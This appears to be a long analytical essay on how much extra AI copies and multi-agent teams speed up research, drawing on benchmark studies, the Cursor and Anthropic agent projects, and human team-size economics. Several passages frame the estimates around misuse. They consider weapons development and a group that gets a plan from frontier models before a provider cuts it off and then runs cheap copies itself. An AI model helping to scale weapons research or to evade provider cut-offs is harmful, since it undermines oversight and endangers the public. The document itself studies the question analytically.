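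Different models still tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all fifteen was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently make the same errors on hard science questions, though there were too few cases to be sure. Bay and Yearick cite a test of nine different models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about two independent judges.

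Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the sameness, since a well-written wrong option is meant to attract everyone. Research begins with open questions, such as what to try next. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 the most similar. In 79% of cases, the average score between one model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a team of different models may add little variety.

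Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that the scores are misleading. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they contain quite different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. No one had measured how varied people's answers would be, either. But their own data still show plenty of repetition. When they asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, and people have made the same comparison since antiquity. The models may have learned this repetition from human writing, but it is still a problem for someone who needs an idea that nobody has had.

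### The apple-picking model

Copies can also use up the results they are able to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how this would happen in research on making AI algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

The possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick fast but can reach only the lower branches. Each month of work picks a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach, so picking gets slower as the tree empties. If g is the share of apples that agents can reach, the share left on the tree is:

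share left = g × e^(−aA − bH) + (1 − g) × e^(−bH)

A and H are the months of work done by agents and by humans, a and b are the rates at which they pick, and e is about 2.718. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. The second term does not contain A, so adding agents cannot shrink it.

In this example, a tree has 1,000 apples, and agents can reach 600 of them (g = 0.6). Agents pick at a rate of a = 0.02 per month of work, four times the rate for people, b = 0.005.

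| Workers, each working for one month | Apples picked by AI copies alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 519 | 393 |
| 200 | 589 | 632 |
| 400 | 600 | 865 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 993 |

A hundred copies find more than a hundred people do, but when both groups double in size, the people find more. This is what Cunningham and Shetty mean by "two agents are not as good as two humans". The first hundred copies find most of what any copy could, and the last six hundred in the table add nothing.

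The speed-up then depends on which apples a project needs. A thousand copies pick their first 519 apples in about three days, while a hundred copies would take a month. So if almost any improvement will do, ten times as many copies do the work ten times as fast. But if the project needs one of the 400 high apples, a thousand copies working alone will never finish it.

Human effort still matters in this model. If people first put in 200 months of work, they leave 368 apples, of which 221 are low enough for the agents to pick. That brings the total picked to 853, far more than the agents could have picked alone. If agents and people cost the same, the best plan is to buy about 75 months of agent work first and then spend the rest on people, because the agents soon run out of apples they can reach. If agents cost a tenth as much, the switch comes after about 200 months of agent work.

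Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of expert work to an algorithm that people had already improved heavily, before progress stalled. They describe this as a very loose reading of the evidence. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions. AI had helped solve about fifty of them quickly, but around six hundred remained, and progress on those had slowed.

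*Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026) reports a similar stall in an automated search for unusual geometric arrangements. The search reached its best scores early and then stopped improving. The researchers concluded that it could not leave the region where it started, so more computing power would not have helped.

Cunningham and Shetty list several things their model leaves out. AI helps people work faster, which would raise the human picking rate. Researchers use past findings to decide where to look next, but the model assumes that finding one apple doesn't help find another. A human discovery can also make new discoveries possible for agents. And progress in AI research depends on scarce computing power for experiments as well as on thought. Human guidance and new discoveries would let the agents contribute for longer than the table suggests, but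 a shortage of computing power would slow them.

The distinction between low apples, which the model can reach, and high apples, which it can't, is also too sharp. In the ten-step example, the chance of success was tiny but not zero, so with enough copies, at least one could have succeeded. For most research problems, nobody knows in advance whether the model can't find the answer or would find it only rarely.

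### Making the copies differ

The easiest way to try to make thousands of copies less alike is to give them different instructions. Schaeffer and Miranda's team tested five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, among the answers the researchers could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference small enough to be chance. So new instructions can make copies give the most common answer less often without adding many new ideas.

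Changing how the copies search may help more than running more of them. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) tested small models on reasoning problems that they had failed to solve in six ordinary random attempts. Another six attempts, using fixed procedures instead of random choices, solved 10–29% of those problems with the same computing power. Tools can help too. Epoch AI pooled all its FrontierMath runs, from several companies' models, and found that 165 of the 290 problems had been solved at least once. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved fourteen problems that no other system had solved, compared with one for 32 runs of GPT-5.

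How much mixing models helps depends on the kind of work. Of the 165 problems in Epoch AI's pool, 140 had been solved by at least two of the six groups of runs, so the models had similar strengths. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unstated problems in office work, found much less overlap. Of the 113 tasks that at least one of the top eight models passed, 44 were passed by exactly one model and only two by all eight. Some of that spread may be luck, but a team using a single model would probably have missed many of those tasks.

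A mixed team also needs models of similar quality. The fifteen-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model partly because it counted weaker models' answers equally. If a leading lab's model is well ahead of the rest, the lab may have nothing suitable to mix it with. Groups that rely on downloadable models have several to choose from, though all of these models may lack the ability the project needs.

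Developers could also train for variety, but common training methods can reduce it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines models trained by rewarding answers that a checker accepts. Such training can raise the success rate of a single attempt while shrinking the set of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Running many copies may therefore help less with a model that looks better in ordinary use.

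In the apple-picking example, a new model can reach apples that no number of copies of the old one could. A model that raised g from 0.6 to 0.8 would put 200 more apples within reach, and a thousand copies could pick nearly all of them within a few weeks. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents' progress to come in jumps like this, although frequent releases may make the overall trend look smooth. If the agents' discoveries extend the next model's reach far enough, the process could sustain itself without human help.

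New models can quickly raise the limit on what repeated runs can solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed that even endless runs of all the models it had tested would solve less than 70% of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark. By June 2026, Digital Applied reported that the best two models each scored about 87% on the corrected version. The corrections account for an unknown part of that rise, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a group whose copies have all stalled on the same problem may gain more from waiting for the next model than from running ten times as many copies of the old one.

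## Can hundreds of agents work on one project?

Copies that each attempt a whole problem need almost no coordination, but agents on a large project build on pieces that others are still working on. If one agent changes how a program stores its data, every agent whose code reads that data has to find out.

Coordinating a project means dividing it into tasks, passing results to whoever needs them, merging the finished pieces, and catching errors before other work depends on them. A single agent can do all of this within its own memory, but a team has to write messages and read files, which takes time and computing power away from the project.

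### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The book's best-known claim, now called Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. People who are already busy have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with.

A team of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten workers make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so a team 100 times as large has 11,100 times as many pairs. Most pairs never need to talk, but if even 1% of the pairs in the larger team do, about 5,000 pairs have to communicate.

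The usual remedy is a coordinator, so that each worker needs only one link. The coordinator can then become the bottleneck. In the earlier example of a 100-week project, 20 weeks of work were serial and 80 were divisible. Suppose the coordinator also has to spend 0.008 weeks (about 80 minutes) on each agent over the whole project, and the others can't get on with their work in the meantime. With N agents, the project takes:

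time in weeks = 20 + 80/N + 0.008 × N

Ten agents take 28.1 weeks, a hundred take 21.6, and a thousand take 28.1 again. Even this modest coordination overhead means that the last 900 agents delay the project by more than six weeks, whereas under Amdahl's law alone they would barely help.

Adding layers of coordinators spreads the load. If each coordinator oversees ten others, a thousand agents need 111 coordinators in three layers, with 1,110 links. But a message between agents in distant parts of the team passes through five coordinators, and each adds a delay and leaves something out. If each coordinator passes on 90% of the important information it receives, only about 59% reaches the recipient.

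*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) compared a team of specialised agents under a coordinator with a single ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, on five small web applications. The team delivered 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the single agent, and used about the same number of tokens. It was slower, taking 215 seconds on average compared with 160, but most of that difference came from one application, so the typical delay may be much smaller.

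Wu and colleagues also varied the size of a team from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. Total token use kept rising as the team grew. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents for most of the applications, and at six for a cinema booking system. An agent can use few tokens because it has little to do, so these results don't establish the best team size. The experiment recorded only tokens, so it doesn't show whether larger teams finished sooner or did better work.

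### Experiments with small teams

The most thorough comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and total computing budget. The latest version covers 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. For example, an agent could work alone, in a team with a central coordinator, or in a team whose members debated each other. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them.

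Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9% of the tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63.1%, an improvement of about 81%. The work divides naturally, because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news about it.

Teams did worst at planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative drop of 39 to 70%. A single agent made a wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the job of checking the stores (which every agent could already see) and a third the crafting. The agents then used much of their budget on messages about the task.

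Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, a team was unlikely to do better. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

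Kim and colleagues report that teams without any coordination amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra computing work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Uncoordinated teams failed on 63% of tasks, centrally coordinated teams on 54% and single agents on 53%. A coordinator that checks the work does seem to stop mistakes from spreading, but it improved final results far less than the amplification figures suggest.

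The equal budgets also limit what the study can show about thousands of copies. Each attempt used about 4,800 tokens on average, which an instance writing 50 tokens a second would produce in a minute and a half. A team had to share that allowance, while someone running a large research project would give every extra agent its own computing power. Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents at once and measured how often they succeeded, not how long they took. Their results are a good reason not to split up a short sequential task, but they are much weaker evidence about a project that would take one agent months.

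Other small experiments suggest that agents are poor at teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". Training may help. Doubleword, which runs AI models for customers, cites a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot, which trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct a group of other agents. By Moonshot's own measurements, the group answered 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 17.8 percentage points higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

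### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a much longer project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports that the work cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor, although for one of them an existing compiler had to do a small part of the job.

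The agents had no coordinator. Each claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder, which stopped others from choosing the same one. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different test. But compiling Linux was a single enormous task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They achieved no more than one agent would have.

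Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already worked. He had GCC compile most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. Each agent had a different set of these files and so found different faults. This method depended on already having a working compiler, and a team building something new has no finished version to compare with.

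The agents eventually reached a limit that had little to do with how many of them there were. New features and bug fixes kept breaking working parts of the compiler, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining weaknesses without much success. The code the compiler produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations turned off.

### Two thousand agents and a browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran a larger team to build a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin began with agents of equal rank that chose their own tasks from a shared file. Agents had to lock the file while updating it, and they often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

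The version that worked had planners and workers. A planner divided its part of the browser into tasks and could appoint further planners below it. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code and reported back to the planner, without talking to other workers. Lin said in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Most of the workers' changes did not conflict, because the planners had given them separate parts of the code.

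Lin had also appointed an agent to check and merge everyone's work, but he removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused delays too, because one typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the team got more done when he let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards.

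Disk speed also limited the agents, because hundreds of them were compiling the browser on one machine at the same time. In a later run, the agents divided the code into many self-contained packages, which reduced the time they spent waiting and raised their output several times over. The amount of work they could do in parallel depended partly on how they had already built the browser.

The team ran for a week without help and wrote more than a million lines of code. It peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, but it can't have kept up that pace for much more than a day, because the whole project contains fewer than 30,000 changes. The browser it built could display Wikipedia and CNN, but only slowly and with JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, switched off.

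Shortly afterwards, a programmer who was annoyed by the publicity built a browser with one agent. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and Willison found the result really impressive. The comparison isn't fair, because the two browsers differ in scope and a person guided the single agent. Still, it is a reason not to judge a team of agents by how much code it writes.

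### The same team, better organised

Later in 2026, Cursor tested how much the organisation itself mattered. Lin gave an earlier and a later version of the system the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told each to write the program from scratch. Both had four hours and the same models. With the model Grok 4.5, according to Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the runs went like this:

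| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Time running | Under 2 hours, then stopped | 4 hours |
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The earlier system made changes at roughly 70 times the rate of the later one, but much of this was agents undoing and redoing each other's work. More than a thousand agents edited the worst file. Different planners also unknowingly built the same component, and the program ended up with three packages for handling database queries.

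The later system required planners to settle design questions themselves and write down the answers where others could find them. When two agents' changes clashed, a neutral third agent resolved the conflict. If a file became too large and heavily used, the system blocked further changes until an agent had split it up.

With Grok 4.5, the later system passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours. Across four combinations of models, it scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the earlier system, and every combination went on to pass all of the tests. Good organisation made the existing copies useful without requiring more of them.

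### A thousand agents and a theorem

The clearest success for a very large team is in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents and a researcher had written it in 11 days. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had repeated the task in 28.7 hours without human direction. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

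That is about nine times as fast as before, but the extra agents account for only part of the speedup. The agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved. They also had a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, so they did not have to work out the main steps of the proof. But they worked without the researcher and the specialised software that had kept the first team organised.

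The new team wrote roughly 2 billion tokens, about a third as many as the old one. Across 1,000 agents and 28.7 hours, that averages only 19 tokens a second per agent. If the model can write at close to the 50 tokens a second assumed in earlier examples, the agents must have spent much of their time reading, checking proofs or waiting.

A formal proof suits a large team unusually well. Once the agents have agreed on the exact wording of a statement, one can prove it while another uses it in a later proof. Much of the later work therefore doesn't have to wait, which shortens the critical path. A computer checks each piece, so the agents don't have to trust each other's work. Even so, Anthropic's early attempts in the first project failed because the agents lost track of what others had done.

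None of these projects directly measured the speed-up from extra copies. That would require timing one agent, or a few, on the same project with the same model and starting material.

### Advantages over human teams

Brooks's law applies only partly to AI teams. Every copy starts with the same general knowledge, so new agents don't have to be taught to program, but they do have to learn about the project. Carlini's agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones and spent a significant part of it getting oriented. Over the two weeks, they read about fourteen tokens for every one they wrote, though some of that reading would have been necessary anyway.

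Agents can also share all their notes and logs with each other at once, while a human expert may take months to pass on what they know. This could matter particularly for weapons work, because secret human projects often keep staff ignorant of each other's tasks to limit what any one person can reveal. Someone running agents on their own computers has less reason to keep them from sharing information.

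But an agent can hold only so much text at a time, which limits the benefit of being able to read everything. If 1,000 agents each write a 500-token note every hour, they produce half a million tokens an hour. An agent that can hold a million tokens would have no room left for its own task after reading two hours of notes. Cursor gives every new agent a guide written by earlier agents, and limits the guide's length partly for this reason. Somebody still has to decide what to leave out, so the team loses information much as a human hierarchy does.

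Agents don't necessarily cooperate, even though they have no careers to protect and don't compete for credit. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that more capable models were not reliably more helpful in tests where agents were told to help each other and lost nothing by doing so. At Cursor, planners repeatedly reversed each other's changes even when they knew about each other.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of an AI team is that its operator can reorganise it in an afternoon. Cursor tried and discarded several structures within a few months, each time running a team, reading its logs and changing its instructions. A company or government laboratory might need years to learn as much about its own organisation. Cursor's peak rate rose from about 1,000 changes an hour in the browser project to about 1,000 a second in the new system, although the SQLite runs show that a high rate is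 not always a good sign. Evidence about the largest workable team therefore goes out of date quickly.

### Who decides what to do next

Checking is harder to improve by adding agents, because a reviewer running on the same model may miss the same mistakes. Many copies can therefore be only as effective as a much smaller number of independent reviewers. Lin found that no single kind of review caught everything, and he had more success combining reviewers that used different models or saw different amounts of the work.

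Judgement about what to do next is a more serious weakness. When Lin's instructions for the browser were vague, agents worked on obscure features that hardly anyone uses. The first version's basic design turned out to be unsuitable for a full browser, and extra work on the parts, by any number of agents, could not have fixed that.

People had also already built or proved each of the four things the agents produced (the compiler, the browser, the database and the proof), and the agents could check each piece against detailed specifications or automatic tests. In original research, the results of one month's work often determine the next month's tasks, so planners can't divide up the whole project at the start. These four successes are therefore better evidence about how well agents carry out a known plan, including rebuilding something that already exists, than about how well they find a new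 one.

With a good plan, most of the agents don't need to be very capable. In one SQLite run, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did the planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the rest. The workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411 of the $1,339 total. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the workers alone cost $9,373. A group that could use the best models only briefly before a provider cut it off might still get a plan from them, then run copies of a cheap model itself to do the remaining work.

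## What happened when human research teams grew?

Nobody has compared how long large and small teams of AI agents take to finish the same project, so most of the evidence about adding workers comes from human teams. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined about 20 million publications and found that the average science or engineering paper had two authors in 1960 and 3.5 in 2000. Whether this history is a good guide to what happens when AI copies are added depends partly on why the human teams grew.

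### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones argued that each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. Newcomers can study for longer, or they can master a smaller part of their field, in which case projects need more people. Jones found signs of both in American patent records, where inventors were getting older at their first patent, switching fields less often and working in larger teams.

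If a project draws on ten specialities that each take five years to learn, one person would have to study for fifty years before starting, while ten specialists could start after five. The project needs the other nine people mainly for their knowledge, even if one person could handle the amount of work.

Large human teams do better than small ones partly because they pool what their members know. The first copy of a model trained on the literature of every field already has whatever the model knows about each speciality, so a second copy adds labour but no knowledge. Evidence from human teams may therefore exaggerate the value of extra copies. The first copy is more valuable for the same reason, especially to a small group with no specialists.

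AI may face some of this burden too. A model can read everything experts publish and still lack their *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A long project also produces new knowledge, often more than one agent can hold at once. The agents then have to specialise in parts of the project, as people do in parts of a field.

### Do small teams have the newer ideas?

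The best-known study of team size is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected 42 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, and scored the ones they could on whether later work treated them as a fresh start. For a paper, the score is:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite this one but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only this one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Scores range from −1, for a paper that others always cite together with its references, to 1. A paper that introduced a new theory of how avalanches and similar events arise scored 0.86. A paper that reported creating a state of matter Bose and Einstein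 had predicted decades earlier scored −0.58, though the work contributed to a Nobel Prize.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty. The average score dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers, although the ten-author papers were more likely to be among the most cited. Scores also fell with team size among papers by the same person.

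The pattern is easy to reproduce. *SciSciNet* (2023), an open database, shows it in 48.6 million publications. Critics doubt that the score measures disruption. A paper's score falls when later papers that cite it also cite its references, so a paper with fifty references tends to score lower than an equally original paper with five. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that larger teams cite more references. When they randomly deleted references until large teams' lists were as short as single authors', the trend reversed. They then scored each paper against one reference at a time. The new score was better at identifying recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning papers, and it rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. They did not test patents or software.

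Other studies found almost no effect in either direction. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, estimated that going from 2 authors to 25 raises a paper's disruption score by 0.09 standard deviations. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper up or down many percentiles. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable assumptions. They found that larger teams scored lower, but questioned whether such a small difference mattered in practice.

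This evidence gives little reason to think that a large team of copies would be less original simply because it is large. It also doesn't show whether larger teams work faster, since the studies count each finished paper's authors but don't measure how long the work took. And someone trying to reproduce a known kind of weapon may need little originality. Even if Wu, Wang and Evans are right, that person mostly needs to develop existing ideas, which they found large teams do.

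Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders who want breakthroughs should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". Someone with a thousand copies of a model could easily split them into a hundred separate teams, but all the teams would share the model's blind spots, whereas separate human teams are less likely to share theirs.

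### Open-source software

Open-source projects keep a public record of who changed which code and when, so researchers can compare team size with output. Two groups at ETH Zurich did this and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3. Doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5, so each person produced more in a larger group. In contrast, a group led by Ingo Scholtes found that output per team member was proportional to team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team added about 10%.

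| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, mostly with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 |
| Who counts as the team | Anyone who changed the code in the same 5 days | Anyone who changed the code in the last 295 days |
| Measure of output | Files changed in 5 days | Characters changed in 7 days |
| Output with ten times the team | About 22 times | About 1.4 times |

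The results depend heavily on how a team is defined. If 100 people have contributed over the past 295 days but only 20 are active this week, Scholtes's method divides the week's work by 100, while Sornette's compares it with 20. Large volunteer projects attract many people who make one small change and leave, which lowers the average in Scholtes's method. Sornette's five-day method can err in the other direction. A rush before a release brings out more developers and more work from each of them, so a burst of output caused by the deadline may seem to come from the extra people.

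Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, argued that the two results conflict less than they seem, because the gain per person fades once more than 30 to 50 developers are active. But Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other group's projects and found that the choice of projects explained only a small part of the disagreement. Output per person fell in 130 of 159 of Sornette's projects when measured with Scholtes's method, and rose in 55 of 58 of Scholtes's projects when measured with Sornette's.

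Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. Sornette's calculation left out periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically weak, which made the average link look stronger. Scholtes's included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code they have already written elsewhere, so small teams looked extremely productive. Correcting both biases narrowed the gap between the two results but did not close it.

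Scholtes later worked on a larger study, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling team size was associated with a 22–30% fall in output per person. At that rate, each doubling would multiply total output by 1.4 to 1.56, and a team ten times as large would produce about three to four times as much. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis on ten projects with four data-collection tools, and output per person fell with team size in every case.

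The three- to fourfold figure is the most useful of these estimates, but it is not a measured speed-up. The researchers did not add developers to projects at random, and popular projects may attract both large teams and many casual contributors. The figure is also based on the number of code changes, many of which may only undo earlier ones, as happened at Cursor.

### Paying to finish sooner

Economists have studied more directly how shortening a project affects its cost. For *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), Edwin Mansfield and colleagues collected companies' estimates of what particular innovations would have cost on faster or slower schedules, and the estimates were higher for faster ones. Samuel Graves estimated in a 1989 review that cutting development time by 1% typically raises costs by roughly 1–2%.

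These figures can be turned into a rough speed-up. If wages are the whole cost, then cost equals staff multiplied by time, and:

speed-up = N^(1/(1 + e))

Here N is how many times larger the staff becomes, and e is the percentage rise in cost for each 1% cut in time. With ten times the staff, work goes about 3.2 times as fast if e is 1 and about 2.2 times as fast if e is 2. Applying the formula to a tenfold increase extrapolates beyond the evidence, since companies were estimating much smaller changes.

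In the 1960s, the economist Frederic Scherer gave three reasons why rushing a project costs more. Teams that start a stage before the previous one has finished have to redo some of the work. Teams that try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, pay for the ones that fail. Each extra person assigned to the same task contributes less than the one before.

The second reason is the most relevant to parallel copies. In this example, each approach takes a year and has a one-in-five chance of working, and there is always another equally promising approach to try.

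| Approaches tried at once | Average time to first success | Average number of approaches paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 11.2 |

Trying five approaches at a time instead of one saves three and a half years and costs about 50% more. Going from five to ten also costs about 50% more, but saves only four months. Cheap AI copies make even ten at a time affordable if each approach consists of reasoning or writing code, but they hardly change the cost of failed attempts if each approach needs its own laboratory.

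Software managers use similar estimates. COCOMO II, a model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, predicts a project's length from the total effort it requires. With typical settings, the formula is approximately:

months = 3.67 × (person-months of work)^0.32

A project that needs 100 person-months of work takes six people about 16 months, and one that needs 1,000 person-months takes thirty people about 33 months. Ten times the work takes about twice as long with five times the staff.

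A manager still can't finish the smaller project much sooner by hiring more people. The model allows a schedule to shrink by at most a quarter, and shrinking it that much raises the total effort by 43%. The 16-month project would take 12 months with about twelve people, so almost doubling the staff gives a speed-up of 1.33. An older model by Lawrence Putnam has no such limit, but shortening the schedule adds more effort. Effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the project's duration, so finishing in half the time takes 16 times the effort and 32 times the staff.

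These limits are generalizations from human projects. They also start from a schedule that assumes a team of sensible size, so they don't measure how much faster six people are than one. Anthropic's thousand agents wrote a formal proof in 28.7 hours, so a minimum measured in human months may mean little for AI. But if the shortest schedule depends on testing a design before building on it, a team of AI copies also has a minimum, even if it is much shorter.

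### How far copies resemble people

Limits that come from the work itself should also apply to AI copies. Gote and colleagues found that developers produced less when more of their changes were to other people's code, even after allowing for team size. An AI agent also has to understand another agent's code before it can change it safely. Someone still has to combine the agents' work, and starting the next stage early can still waste effort.

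The other losses in growing human teams apply much less to AI. Copies need no general training, don't compete for credit, and don't lose interest and leave after one contribution. A company that wants ten times as many experts may also have to hire less able ones, while each added copy is as capable as the first.

One explanation Sornette and colleagues offered for their result is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Copies of the same model all have the same ability, so adding more cannot bring in an unusually gifted one, although one copy may get lucky.

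Human research teams with ten times the staff had roughly two to four times the speed or output. Those figures are probably too low for AI copies doing work that divides as easily as checking many separate files, and they could be too high when all the copies are stuck on the same question. The human record doesn't support assuming that a thousand times the workers means a thousand times the speed.

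Human leadership may also limit what extra copies can do. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which one leader supplies the judgement, while staff and AI carry out the work:

output = judgement^(1 − β) × execution^β

The leader's judgement stays fixed, and β (beta) sets how much output rises with extra execution. With Fourie's benchmark value of 0.6, ten times the execution produces about four times the output, and a thousand times produces about 63 times. These gains are in throughput, because the leader can spread the work over many projects. Fourie chose a plausible range for β instead of measuring it. Fourie also found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper through 2025, a period before most researchers had begun using coding agents.

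The model is most useful for projects in which a person still decides what to try and which results to believe. A weapons laboratory with experienced leaders could direct many more AI copies well than a group with no expert could, even if both had the same AI and number of chips. That advantage would shrink if the AI could also make these decisions well.

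## How much faster does a field move when research effort multiplies?

Most of the human evidence so far concerns single projects and teams. Economists who study long-run growth look at whole fields, asking how much faster a technology would improve if many times as many people worked on it. They usually answer with a single equation. The economist Phil Trammell observes in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* that almost every forecast of advanced AI that uses a growth model relies on this equation.

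### The standard equation

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. A is the level the technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a wheat field, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

The *research exponent*, λ (lambda), reflects *duplication*, the effort lost when several researchers find the same thing at the same time. If λ is 1, no effort is lost and doubling it doubles the pace. If λ is 0, extra effort adds nothing. β (beta, unrelated to the β in Fourie's model) measures *depletion*, how much harder new results become to find once researchers have found the easier ones. If β is 0, they become no harder. The larger β is, the more each advance slows the next.

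Small differences in λ matter enormously when effort rises a thousandfold:

| λ | Pace with 10 times the effort | Pace with 1,000 times the effort | Time to make ten years' progress with 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 16 times | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 4 days |

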